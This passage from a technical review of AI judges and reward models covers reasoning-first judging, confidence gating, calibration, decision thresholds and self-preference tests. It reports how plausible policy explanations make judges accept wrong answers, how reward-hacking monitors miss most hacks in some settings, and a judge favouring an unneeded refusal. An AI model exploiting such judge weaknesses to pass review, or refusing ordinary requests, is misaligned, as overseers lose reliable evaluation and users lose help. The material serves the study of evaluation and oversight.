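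Reasoning also made verdicts steadier. In Jayarao's tests, when the two responses swapped places, the 4-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict 91% of the time with reasoning and 83% without. When another model had padded the worse response with extra words, consistency was 83% with reasoning and 74% without. Some of this follows from higher accuracy, since a judge that has identified the right answer is less likely to be swayed by anything else.

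### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Accuracy measures whether a judge's verdicts are correct, regardless of its reasons. Another of Zhang's examples is a medical multiple-choice question in which one option concerned testing vibration sense with a tuning fork. The quick judge picked the right response, but its stated reasons were that the response was more detailed and committed to a single option. The reasoning judge concluded that the question was really about vibration sense and picked the wrong response. Zhang and colleagues present this as reasoning that brings in irrelevant considerations, but it looks at least as much like a factual error about medicine.

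The quick judge chose the more detailed response in both examples, which was the wrong choice for the maths problem but the right one for the medical question. A benchmark gives it full credit for the medical verdict. A judge that prefers more detailed responses will score well wherever better responses happen to be longer, but will do badly once a policy starts producing long, wrong ones.

Two examples don't show how common this is. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that about a quarter of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. At that rate, a judge that is right on 80% of pairs would be right for sound reasons on only 60% of all pairs.

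For ranking responses, the 80% is the figure that matters at first. Someone who shows the critiques to users, or feeds them back to the policy to revise its answer, needs the 60%. An expert can measure that figure on about 50 pairs by writing down the decisive difference between the two responses in each pair before seeing the judge's output, then counting how many of the judge's correct verdicts mention it.

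### Why reasoning can make scores coarser

Most of these gains come from judges that compare two responses. When a judge scores each response alone, reasoning first can make its judgments worse. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) traced this to the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible scores.

A judge asked for a score from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each number. Users often take only the most likely number. They can instead take the mean:

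mean score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 9 × P(9)

Suppose a judge that answers immediately gives response A a 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is √0.6, or about 0.77. If the judge reasons first, it may give 7 with probability 1. The mean is still 7, but the standard deviation falls to 0, and the output no longer shows that 6 and 8 were almost as likely as 7 before the judge reasoned.

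The loss matters when the judge has to rank two responses. Suppose the quick judge gives response B a 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities 0.2, 0.45 and 0.35. Its mean is 7.15, so B ranks just above A. If reasoning turns both distributions into a certain 7, the responses tie and the slight preference for B disappears. Taking the mean can't recover it, because the mean of a single certain score is that score.

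This sharpening happens because the judge's score depends on the one line of argument it has written. For example, if the judge writes that a response is accurate but incomplete, that sentence largely determines the score. Another sample of the reasoning might have led to a different score.

Wang's team measured the effect on four judges. On the 1-to-9 scale, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores was about 0.8 without reasoning and 0.3 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B it was about 0.8 and 0.5. These are Llama's accuracies on RewardBench when it scored each response alone:

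| | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Score at once | 72.2 | 79.3 |

Dropping the reasoning helped Llama by 2.6 points when using the most likely score and by 6.6 when using the mean. Much of the mean's extra gain came from ties. Without reasoning, Llama's most likely scores were equal on 35% of pairs, and the mean was higher for the better response on 69% of those. GPT-4o was much less sensitive, scoring 87.4 with reasoning and 88.0 without it when using the mean.

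The spread can also be useful. One variant subtracts the downward part of the spread from the mean, which penalises a response that might be bad. For response A the downward part is √(0.3 × 1), or 0.55, so A drops from 7 to 6.45, while a response certain to score 7 stays at 7. In the tests without reasoning, this variant added about half a point on RewardBench for both Llama and GPT-4o.

These results fit with those of Jayarao and Zhang better than they seem to. Wang and colleagues used older models that wrote a brief explanation when prompted, and their result may not carry over to models trained to reason at length. Reasoning first also usually helped when the judges had to name the better of two responses, which is the format in which the later studies found large gains. Llama, for example, scored 74.2 with reasoning and 68.6 without. For pointwise scores, it is worth testing a judge that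 doesn't reason, using the mean of its score distribution, before adding reasoning. Averaging over several sampled chains of reasoning should also restore some of the spread in that distribution, but it takes several times as much computation.

### Reasoning written by the policy

Many policies now produce a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and it seems natural to let the judge read it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested the effect by giving judges the same answers with and without the reasoning that produced them. The judges had to say whether they were certain or uncertain that the answer was right, without reasoning first themselves.

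In one test, Qwen3-32B answered 500 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and got 35.6% right. Qwen3-14B then judged the answers.

| What the judge saw | Answers accepted | Agreement with the truth | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 69.4% | 56.2% | 60% |
| Answer and reasoning | 94.2% | 40.6% | 92% |

The last column follows from their figures. With the reasoning in view, the judge barely filtered the answers. A judge that accepted everything would have been right on 35.6% of them, only five points less than this judge.

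Showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer can appear to help when the test set is easy. Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the problems in GSM8K. When it judged GSM8K answers, seeing the reasoning raised its agreement from 75.2% to 94.6%, because it then accepted 99% of them. On a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder maths problems, seeing the reasoning lowered agreement for five of six judges. Qwen3-14B's agreement fell from 80.0% to 56.4%, and GPT-4o's from 95.7% to 90.0%.

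Stronger judges sometimes benefited from seeing the reasoning. On factual answers from the small Qwen3-8B, it raised DeepSeek-V3.1's agreement from 63.4% to 76.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 75.8% to 84.0%. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, seeing the reasoning lowered Claude's agreement from 90.0% to 55.8% and GPT-4o's from 88.0% to 51.6%. Strength therefore seems to protect a judge mainly against reasoning from weaker models, which is a problem for anyone who wants to supervise a policy as strong as the judge.

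Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, on topics such as the length of the Earth's orbit. Inserting them at the beginning cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4%, and inserting them at the end cut it to 39.2%. The answers hadn't changed, so the judge was apparently responding to how smoothly the argument read as well as to whether it was right.

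A later study separates two things that could be going wrong. A judge might become worse at telling right from wrong answers, or it might simply become more willing to accept both. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges an image, a question and an answer, with or without an explanation that supported the answer. GPT-5.4 mini had written the answers, 96 of them wrong and 84 right. These are the average rejection rates:

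| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| The policy's own reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to analyse yes-or-no decisions, turns each pair of rates into two numbers. Let z be the function that converts a rate into its position on a standard normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0. Then

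discrimination = z(wrong rejected) − z(right rejected)

criterion = ½ × [z(wrong rejected) + z(right rejected)]

These formulas give a discrimination of −0.19 + 0.73 = 0.54 and a criterion of −0.46 for the bare-answer averages. With a plain justification, discrimination is 0.61 and the criterion is −0.84. The judges became more lenient, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues got the same result when they calculated these values for each judge separately. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a user who tracked only accuracy would have missed that the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 13 points.

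Adding persuasive rhetoric to an ordinary justification made no difference on average, so a policy can mislead a judge without trying to. The effect depended on the justification supporting the particular answer. Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter.

Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. This may not hold generally for Luna, because a plain justification lowered its rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8% on a separate set of questions about objects in everyday scenes.

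Reasoning before the verdict did not protect judges against the policy's reasoning when Cai's team tested six open judges. When wrong answers came without explanations, asking the judges to reason first raised their average rating of these answers from 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding explanations raised the ratings further. Instructing judges to be conservative worked better on average. Across ten judges facing persuasive arguments, it increased the rejection of wrong answers by a quarter. The increase was 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3-12B, but InternVL3.5-8B got slightly worse, so the instruction needs testing on each judge.

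If only the final answer matters, the safest default is to hide the policy's reasoning from the judge. When the reasoning itself needs checking, as with a proof, the judge has to see it. The sample used to test the judge should then include plenty of wrong answers with convincing explanations, and the user should look at the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

### Always, never or only when unsure

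A judge's reasoning helps on some items and is wasted on others, so it makes sense to use it selectively. CAMEL, the pairwise judge from Zhu and colleagues, reflects only when the confidence of its one-token verdict is below the threshold, which is 5 by default. To discourage the reflection from merely repeating the first verdict, they trained the judge on every pair twice, once with "A" forced as the first verdict and once with "B".

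| Benchmark | Never reflect | Reflect when unsure | Always reflect | Share reflected on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.5 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 33% |
| RM-Bench | 74.8 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 41% |
| JudgeBench | 65.2 | 69.1 | 71.6 | 66% |

On RewardBench, the gate captured 83% of the gain from reflection by using it on a third of the pairs. On RM-Bench, it captured 76% of the gain with 41% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, it captured 61% of the gain with 66% of the pairs, which is no better than choosing pairs at random. The accuracies are somewhat uncertain, because the paper's table of thresholds gives figures for the same default setting that differ by two or three points.

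How well the gate works depends on how well the judge's confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones. Confident verdicts were wrong 3% of the time on RewardBench, 12.5% on RM-Bench and 23% on JudgeBench, compared with 19%, 37% and 43% for unsure ones. If the judge's probabilities were accurate, fewer than 1% of verdicts above the threshold would be wrong, so the probabilities need recalibrating. They can still be good enough to sort verdicts by how likely they are to be wrong.

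Reflection would not fix some confident mistakes. When a user asked how best to demolish an old building on their own land, CAMEL confidently chose a response that refused to help, and chose it again when forced to reflect. On RewardBench, forced reflection would have fixed only 10 of the 61 confident mistakes. On RM-Bench it would have fixed 385 of 877, so a higher threshold may help there. Raising the threshold to 7 did add 2.3 points on RM-Bench, using 55% more tokens. On RewardBench it added 0.1 points and used 88% more tokens.

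The judge also has to be trained so that reflection improves its verdicts. Always reflecting added 3.5 points on average for a version trained with reinforcement learning, but only 0.4 for a version that had learned only to imitate correct verdicts. There is thin evidence for Zhu and colleagues' claim that the forced first verdicts are crucial too, since the judge averaged 82.9 with this training and 82.7 without it when it reflected on every pair.

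A router makes the decision before the judge gives any verdict. Zhang's team trained one called RACER, a small neural network that reads numerical summaries of the prompt and the two responses. Its training data record, for about 40,000 pairs, whether the quick and the reasoning judge were each right and how many tokens each used. In essence, the router chooses reasoning when

gain in the chance of a right verdict > λ × extra cost

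Training adjusts λ until the average cost fits the budget. If a quick verdict costs 1 unit, a reasoned one costs 6 and λ is 0.02, reasoning has to raise the chance of a correct verdict by more than 10 percentage points to be chosen. To prepare for unfamiliar data, RACER also gives extra weight to training pairs that the chosen judge got wrong. At the setting used for the benchmark tests, such a pair counts about 2.7 times as much as one the judge got right.

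The clearest figures come from two 8-billion-parameter judges. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives the quick verdicts, and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gives the rest.

| Routing | Accuracy | Cost relative to quick verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3 | 1.0 |
| Reason on a random share | 73.0 | 2.4 |
| RACER, small budget | 79.4 | 2.1 |
| RACER, larger budget | 80.9 | 2.9 |
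| Always reason | 79.9 | 4.1 |

RACER, which routes each pair to either a quick judge or a reasoning judge, beat constant reasoning with 70% of the compute. This is possible because the quick judge is right on some pairs that the reasoning judge gets wrong. With Qwen3 judges, RACER matched constant reasoning with about half the compute on data like its training data. On outside benchmarks, it still did better than using reasoning on a random share of pairs. A router trained on material that needs only short reasoning may exceed its compute budget on material that needs longer reasoning.

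Letting the judge decide whether to reason does not work. When Zhang and colleagues prompted Qwen3 judges to state whether they needed to reason about a pair, the output was yes more than 99% of the time.

Reasoning on every item makes sense for maths, code and proofs, and wherever the volume is small enough that the cost hardly matters. Quick verdicts suit high-volume pointwise scoring, with the mean of the judge's score distribution taken as the score, and policy questions for which someone has written a good rubric. For a mixed stream of pairwise comparisons, a confidence gate is worth trying first because it needs no router and only a small sample of extra labels. It requires access to the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

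The 200 labeled pairs from the actual workload can show whether the judge should reason first. The user runs the judge on all of them in both modes and counts the verdicts that reasoning corrects and those it spoils. Suppose it corrects 24 and spoils 8, a net gain of 8 percentage points. The user then sorts the pairs by the quick judge's confidence. If 20 of the 24 corrections fall in the least confident third, a gate that triggers reasoning only for that third will keep most of the benefit with about a third of the reasoning compute. If the corrections are spread evenly, as they seem to be on JudgeBench, the gate does no better than choosing pairs at random, and the choice is between using reasoning on every pair and not using it at all.

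## Turning scores into probabilities and thresholds

A confidence gate only needs a judge's low-confidence verdicts to be wrong more often than its high-confidence ones. But when a pipeline accepts some outputs automatically, rejects others and sends the rest to a person, its thresholds only make sense if the scores are accurate as probabilities. If a hospital accepts every summary scored 0.95 because it can tolerate one error in 20, about 95% of those summaries have to be right.

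Ranking doesn't require calibrated scores, because any change that keeps the scores in the same order also keeps the ranking (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025, *Know What You Don't Know*). Suppose three responses have a 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 chance of being right, and an evaluator reports half of each figure. Best-of-N still picks the first response, but a threshold of 0.5 now rejects all three.

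### Measuring calibration

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a user sorts verdicts into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting them by group size. Suppose an evaluator gives 200 verdicts at 0.95, of which 150 are right, and 100 verdicts at 0.60, of which 55 are right. The accuracies are 0.75 and 0.55, so

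ECE = (200/300) × |0.95 − 0.75| + (100/300) × |0.60 − 0.55| = 0.15

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better for both measures. They can disagree, as two ways of correcting the same 300 verdicts show:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
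| 0.95 and 0.60, as given | 0.15 | 0.235 |
| Corrected to 0.75 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.208 |
| 0.683 for every verdict | 0 | 0.216 |

The last row replaces every confidence with the overall accuracy. This makes the ECE perfect, but the confidences no longer help decide which verdicts a person should check. The Brier score is worse than in the second row because it also depends on how well the confidences separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Even a perfectly calibrated evaluator has a Brier score above 0 unless it is always certain, so the score is mainly useful for comparing evaluators on the same data.

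ECE also depends on how many groups the user chooses, and it doesn't show whether the evaluator is too confident or too cautious. A table of confidence and accuracy for each group shows which, and it needs no extra labels.

### Scalar reward models

Platt scaling turns a raw score s into a probability with two fitted numbers:

probability = σ(a × s + b)

Platt scaling converts a score s into a probability σ(as + b), where σ is the logistic function. The user chooses a and b to make the outcomes in a small labeled sample as probable as possible. For a model trained on preference pairs, s is the difference between two responses' scores. If the difference is 1.2, the Bradley–Terry formula σ(s) gives a probability of 0.77 that the higher-scoring response is preferred. If labeled pairs show that the model is overconfident, the fit might give a = 0.5 and b = 0, which lowers the probability to σ(0.6),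 or about 0.65. Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order as long as a is positive, so it can't make a poor evaluator better at ranking.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used Platt scaling to test a reward model they had trained on 186,000 responses from real chats. A language model had inferred each user's satisfaction, mostly from the user's next message. They fitted a and b on half of RM-Bench's normal-difficulty pairs and measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half. ArmoRM, which was trained on preference pairs, had an ECE of 8.81%. Both ECEs come from fitting and testing on the same benchmark, so a user who applies the fitted a and b to a new task should expect larger errors. Keeping only the half of the verdicts with a score difference above 0.2 raised accuracy from under 80% to 87%.

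A calibrated score difference gives the probability that A is better than B, but both could still be bad. A single Bradley–Terry score has no fixed zero point, so a user can't safely read it as a probability. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) applied the sigmoid function directly to the scores that Skywork V2, the leading scalar model on RewardBench 2, gave to single answers from PPE. The resulting probability was 0.90 where 47% of the answers were right.

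Fitting Platt scaling to single scores with outcome labels fixes the average error, but it applies the same correction to every prompt, so any differences in zero point between prompts remain. The alternative is to train the model on absolute labels. Peng and colleagues trained a model on four satisfaction levels, and its score is the expected level. On 948 held-out chats, it separated satisfied from dissatisfied users clearly better than models trained on pairs. However, the test favored it because the chats came from the same source as its training data and were labeled the same way.

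*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives each response a probability for every rating on a scale. The model learns from preference pairs and from labels of "good", "normal" or "bad", which tie parts of the scale to levels of quality. When the probability is spread over many ratings, a person can review the response, even if its average rating is high.

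### Generative judges

Judges tend to be overconfident however a user reads their confidence. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which first appeared in August 2025, tested 14 judges on 350 JudgeBench pairs. They obtained confidence in three ways: asking the judge to state it, counting how many of ten repeated verdicts agreed, and comparing the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". GPT-4o's ECE was 0.39, 0.47 and 0.45 respectively. These are some of the results for stated confidence:

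| Judge | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77% | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 |

Accuracy and ECE add up to between 88% and 95% for ten of the 14 judges. This would happen if each judge gave a confidence of about 90% regardless of how often it was right. The better judges may therefore have lower ECE mostly because they are right more often, rather than because they give lower confidence when they are wrong.

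Six of the judges were right on fewer than half the pairs, which is worse than random guessing. The scoring was probably stricter than simple agreement. It may, for example, have counted a verdict as wrong if it changed with the order of the responses. This could account for part of the measured overconfidence. All 14 judges are old, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

One correction estimates confidence from the judge's hidden state instead of its words. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, December 2025) does this with linear probes, each a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state at the last token of the judge's output. The paper chooses the weights to minimize the Brier score on PPE, using labels for whether each verdict was right, and leaves the judge unchanged. The table gives ECE for stated confidence and then for the probe. The probes were not trained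 on data from JudgeBench or RewardBench.

| Judge | PPE, checkable answers | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.174 → 0.075 | 0.188 → 0.119 | 0.038 → 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 0.131 → 0.025 | 0.145 → 0.077 | 0.045 → 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.108 → 0.028 | 0.107 → 0.059 | 0.027 → 0.106 |

Probes cut calibration error (ECE) on JudgeBench by a third to a half but increased it on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to RewardBench being easier. A judge that always gives high confidence scores looks well calibrated on a benchmark where it is nearly always right, while a probe trained on harder material is underconfident there. ECE measured on easy items is therefore a poor guide to a judge's calibration on hard ones.

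Ten repeated verdicts took about ten times as much compute as a probe and were usually worse calibrated, since a model can make the same mistake every time. On JudgeBench, taking the share of agreeing verdicts as confidence gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge an ECE of 0.224, worse than asking the judge to state its confidence. Probes need access to the hidden state, which commercial services rarely provide. Users of those services can still apply Platt scaling to the stated confidence. Token probabilities read after written reasoning are a weaker starting point, because reasoning narrows the spread of a judge's scores.

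### Step-level verifiers

A verifier's step score, like the labels it learns from, can estimate either whether the step is right or whether the policy will reach the right answer from that step. Only the second estimate depends on the policy.

Park and colleagues measured the second kind of calibration. They took partial solutions from six policies, had each policy repeatedly finish its own, and compared the share of correct answers with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The problems came from MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and from two years of the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The last two columns give ECE before and after their correction.

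| Policy | MATH500 problems solved | ECE on MATH500 | ECE on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.24 → 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 → 0.15 | 0.28 → 0.08 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 → 0.09 | 0.48 → 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.40 → 0.09 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80% | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.35 → 0.10 |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Every policy except the weakest had larger errors on AIME than on MATH500. On MATH500, weaker policies had larger errors, but on AIME the weakest policies had the smallest. Perhaps the verifier gives their failed attempts low scores, while a stronger policy's failed attempts look convincing and score higher.

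Some of this comes from how the score is interpreted, not from a fault in the verifier. Qwen's developers trained it on labels filtered for whether each step was right, and its input doesn't identify the policy that will continue the solution. On ProcessBench, where people marked whether each step was right, Agnihotri and Kapoor measured an ECE of only 0.012 for the same verifier after Platt scaling with 100 labeled solutions.

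Park and colleagues corrected the verifier by replacing its head with one that predicts low, middle and high estimates of the chance of success. They trained it on repeated continuations of solutions to 500 other MATH problems. Simpler methods that apply one rule to every score, including temperature scaling, worked less well, particularly on AIME.

The low estimate is useful for deciding how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a chance C of at least one success is

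N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

For C = 0.99 and p = 0.5, that gives 7 attempts. If p is really 0.1, the chance that at least one of 7 attempts succeeds is only 52%, and reaching 99% takes 44 attempts, so an overconfident verifier makes the rule stop sampling too early. With raw scores, this rule sampled about one solution per MATH500 problem, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed at 80% accuracy. With corrected scores, accuracy reached 83.7%. Always drawing 64 samples reached 85.4%, but the rule used only 23% as many.

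The correction may not work as well in other tests. In *Distributional Process Reward Models* (May 2026), Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald proposed predicting the whole range of plausible success rates using conditional optimal transport. They tested the same verifier with the same policies but found much larger raw errors, so their figures aren't comparable with those in the table. After their correction, ECE on AIME was 0.09 for the weakest policy but 0.30 to 0.42 for the other five. Their own version of the 2025 method left errors of 0.42 to 0.55. Both corrections were trained on MATH problems, and neither made the verifier's scores safe to use as probabilities on AIME in this test.

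Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts in October 2026:

score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here q₁ is the success rate of the policy that produced the verifier's training labels, and q₂ is that of the policy now in use. If the score is 0.8, q₁ is 0.7 and q₂ is 0.4, the verifier's own mistake accounts for 0.1 of the error and the switch to a weaker policy for 0.3. The paper's verifier has several heads. It gives more weight to the heads it predicts will be reliable for the solution at hand, then shifts weight toward the lower scores. Average ECE on four benchmarks of questions with images fell from 0.257 to 0.186, but a score of 0.9 from such a verifier still can't be read as a 90% chance of success.

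### A direct comparison with equal labels

Most calibration results come from different data for each kind of evaluator. In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor compared a decision model, a judge and a scalar reward model after giving all three the same number of labels. Both work at FuturixAI, which built the decision model, FxAI-DM.

The judge was Qwen3.8-27B, the language model underlying FxAI-DM. It received the same prompts and answered immediately, through the probabilities of the option letters. The scalar model was Skywork V2, which is less than a third the size of the other two. Agnihotri and Kapoor split each benchmark in half 20 times, each time fitting every evaluator's calibration on 100 items from one half and testing it on the other. The Brier scores below are comparable only within a row.

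| Benchmark | Scalar model | Judge | Decision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, single answers | 0.217 | 0.222 | 0.184 |
| JudgeBench | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.297 |
| RM-Bench | 0.079 | 0.219 | 0.160 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.153 | 0.215 | 0.214 |

In nearly every split, the decision model was best on the first two benchmarks and the scalar model was best on the last two. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the scalar model's wins to its training on 26 million preference pairs, since those benchmarks also use pairs. But JudgeBench consists of pairs too, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

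After calibration, the decision model and the judge had almost the same ECE on PPE, 0.058 and 0.059, but the decision model separated right from wrong answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.71. Comparing ECE alone would have missed this difference. The decision model's extra training seems to matter more than its head, since a new head trained on the original Qwen model's hidden states still did worse than FxAI-DM on three of the four benchmarks.

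Next they tested whether calibration holds as a policy changes during training. They calibrated the decision model and the judge on 1,024 maths answers from four other models, fixed those settings, and used each evaluator as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B. Over the 25,600 answers generated in each run, ECE was 0.074 for the decision model and 0.141 for the judge. Both were too cautious on average. The comparison isn't perfectly matched because the two policies generated different answers to the same problems, and the scalar model wasn't included.

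The better-calibrated reward did not clearly produce a better policy. These are the policy's scores on MATH500 after 100 training steps:

| Reward | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Judge | 75.5% |
| Decision model | 76.8% |
| Checking against the answer key | 76.9% |

As a learned reward, the decision model matched the answer key without seeing any answers. Its 1.3-point lead over the judge could be luck, since the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to +3.1 and there was only one run per reward. The training method compares answers to the same prompt, so an evaluator that is equally overconfident about all of them does little harm.

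On hard problems, the decision model became overconfident. The researchers trained another policy only on 1,758 problems that the original policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The decision model gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were right. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 65% of the right answers and 9–10% of the wrong ones. Because most answers were wrong, about four in ten of those it accepted were wrong. The new policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the answer key, though that gap could also be due to chance.

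Calibration fitted on maths carried over to some other subjects. Answers that the decision model had originally scored above 0.9 were right 94% of the time on MMLU-Pro and 91% on checkable instructions, but only 74% on code and 76% on graduate-level science. Reading code without running it can't establish that it will pass every test. Refitting with 100 labeled code answers cut the ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

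The decision model also located the first wrong step better than a dedicated verifier, even though FuturixAI had not trained it on step labels. Its F1 on ProcessBench was 77.2, compared with 72.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 68.2 for the judge. But it is almost four times the size of the 7B verifier and scores slightly below the verifier's 72-billion-parameter version. One general evaluator can therefore do both jobs well, but the result doesn't show that dedicated step-level verifiers are unnecessary.

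### Choosing thresholds

With calibrated probabilities, thresholds follow from costs. Suppose accepting a wrong output costs 20 units, having a person check an output costs 1, and discarding a right output costs 4. If an output is right with probability p, the expected costs are

accept: 20 × (1 − p)
check: 1
reject: 4 × p

Accepting has the lowest expected loss when p is above 0.95, and rejecting does when p is below 0.25. Everything in between should go to a person. If verdicts with p = 0.96 are right only 75% of the time, each automatic acceptance has an average loss of 5 units, five times that of a check.

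Rare failures cause a different problem. Suppose 1% of outputs are bad, and an evaluator flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged outputs, or 15%, are bad. The general formula, with base rate π, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, is

share of flags that are bad = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

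| Bad outputs | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 65% |
| 20% | 5% | 82% |

An evaluator that did well on a test set where half the outputs were bad can therefore be unfit to reject outputs automatically when only 1% are bad. It can still help decide which outputs people check. In the first row, reviewers would read 6% of the outputs and find 90% of the bad ones. If a second evaluator had the same rates, 77% of the outputs flagged by both would be bad, but only if the two evaluators' mistakes were independent. Two judges built from the same language model would probably share many mistakes.

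The base rate also affects calibration. When bad outputs are rare, developers usually add extra ones to the labeled sample so that there are enough to learn from, but the fitted probabilities of an output being bad are then too high for the real workload. Suppose half of the sample is bad and a score corresponds to a 90% chance of being bad, or odds of 9 to 1. In a workload where 1% of outputs are bad, the odds are 9 × (1/99), or about 0.09, which is a probability of about 8%. This correction assumes that the bad outputs in the sample resemble those in the workload.

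A user who only wants to cap false alarms doesn't need probabilities. They can score outputs known to be good and set the threshold so that it flags 5% of them. With 200 good outputs, that means 10 flags, and the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7% to 9.0%. They should then check the rate on good outputs that weren't used to choose the threshold. Measuring how many bad outputs the threshold catches requires a separate set of outputs known to be bad.

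Each evaluator needs a separately fitted threshold for each task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) fitted thresholds for judges that looked for reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, aiming for 5% false alarms. On coding tasks, the right threshold was 10% of the top score for Kimi K2.5, 30% for Qwen3-235B and 40% for GLM 5.1. For Qwen3-235B on medical questions it was 70%, and the judge then caught only 14% of the hacks.

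Sometimes no threshold meets the target. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the top score to 11% of the honest coding answers, so even the strictest threshold flagged too many. Qwen3-235B gave the top score to about a quarter of the honest answers when judging biographies. In such cases, the remedy is a finer score or a different judge. It also helps to compare false-alarm rates across groups of outputs, because a judge that is well calibrated overall can still be biased.

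Thresholds need rechecking whenever the policy, the prompt or the mix of tasks changes. One quick check is to have a person label 100 randomly chosen outputs that the pipeline accepted. If they all had scores near 0.95 and the scores are still accurate, about five should be wrong. Twelve or more errors would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so that many would be a good reason to stop accepting outputs automatically until someone has refitted the scores.

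## Testing for self-preference

Self-preference is an evaluator's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of related models, higher than their quality warrants. An evaluator can have this bias even if it is accurate and well calibrated overall. The bias does the most damage when the evaluator compares models, for example to help a buyer choose between two systems, or filters training data written by several models.

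### Separating bias from quality

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's and prefers its own 73% of the time. It may be biased, or its answers may be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express the problem by adding a bias term b to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(judge prefers its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

Here δ is the true difference in quality. An unbiased judge with better answers (δ = 1, b = 0) and a biased judge with equally good answers (δ = 0, b = 1) both give 0.73. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a test needs information about quality from another source.

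On tasks with checkable answers, δ comes from the answer key. On other tasks, other judges or people can grade the same items to estimate δ. The most thorough design has every judge grade every model, which separates how good a model's answers are from how favorably a particular judge grades them.

Suppose a judge sees 200 pairs in which its own answer is wrong and another model's is right. It picks its own wrong answer in 70 pairs, or 35%. An outside judge picks the same wrong answer in 40 pairs, or 20%. Some wrong answers are evidently convincing to other judges too, so only the extra 15 points could be self-preference. If the two judges' errors are independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 6 to 24 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

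The judge may simply be worse at judging than the outside judge, however. To check, the user needs pairs in which a third model wrote the wrong answer:

| Who wrote the wrong answer | Judge picks it | Outside judge picks it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 35% | 20% | 15 points |
| A third model | 24% | 20% | 4 points |

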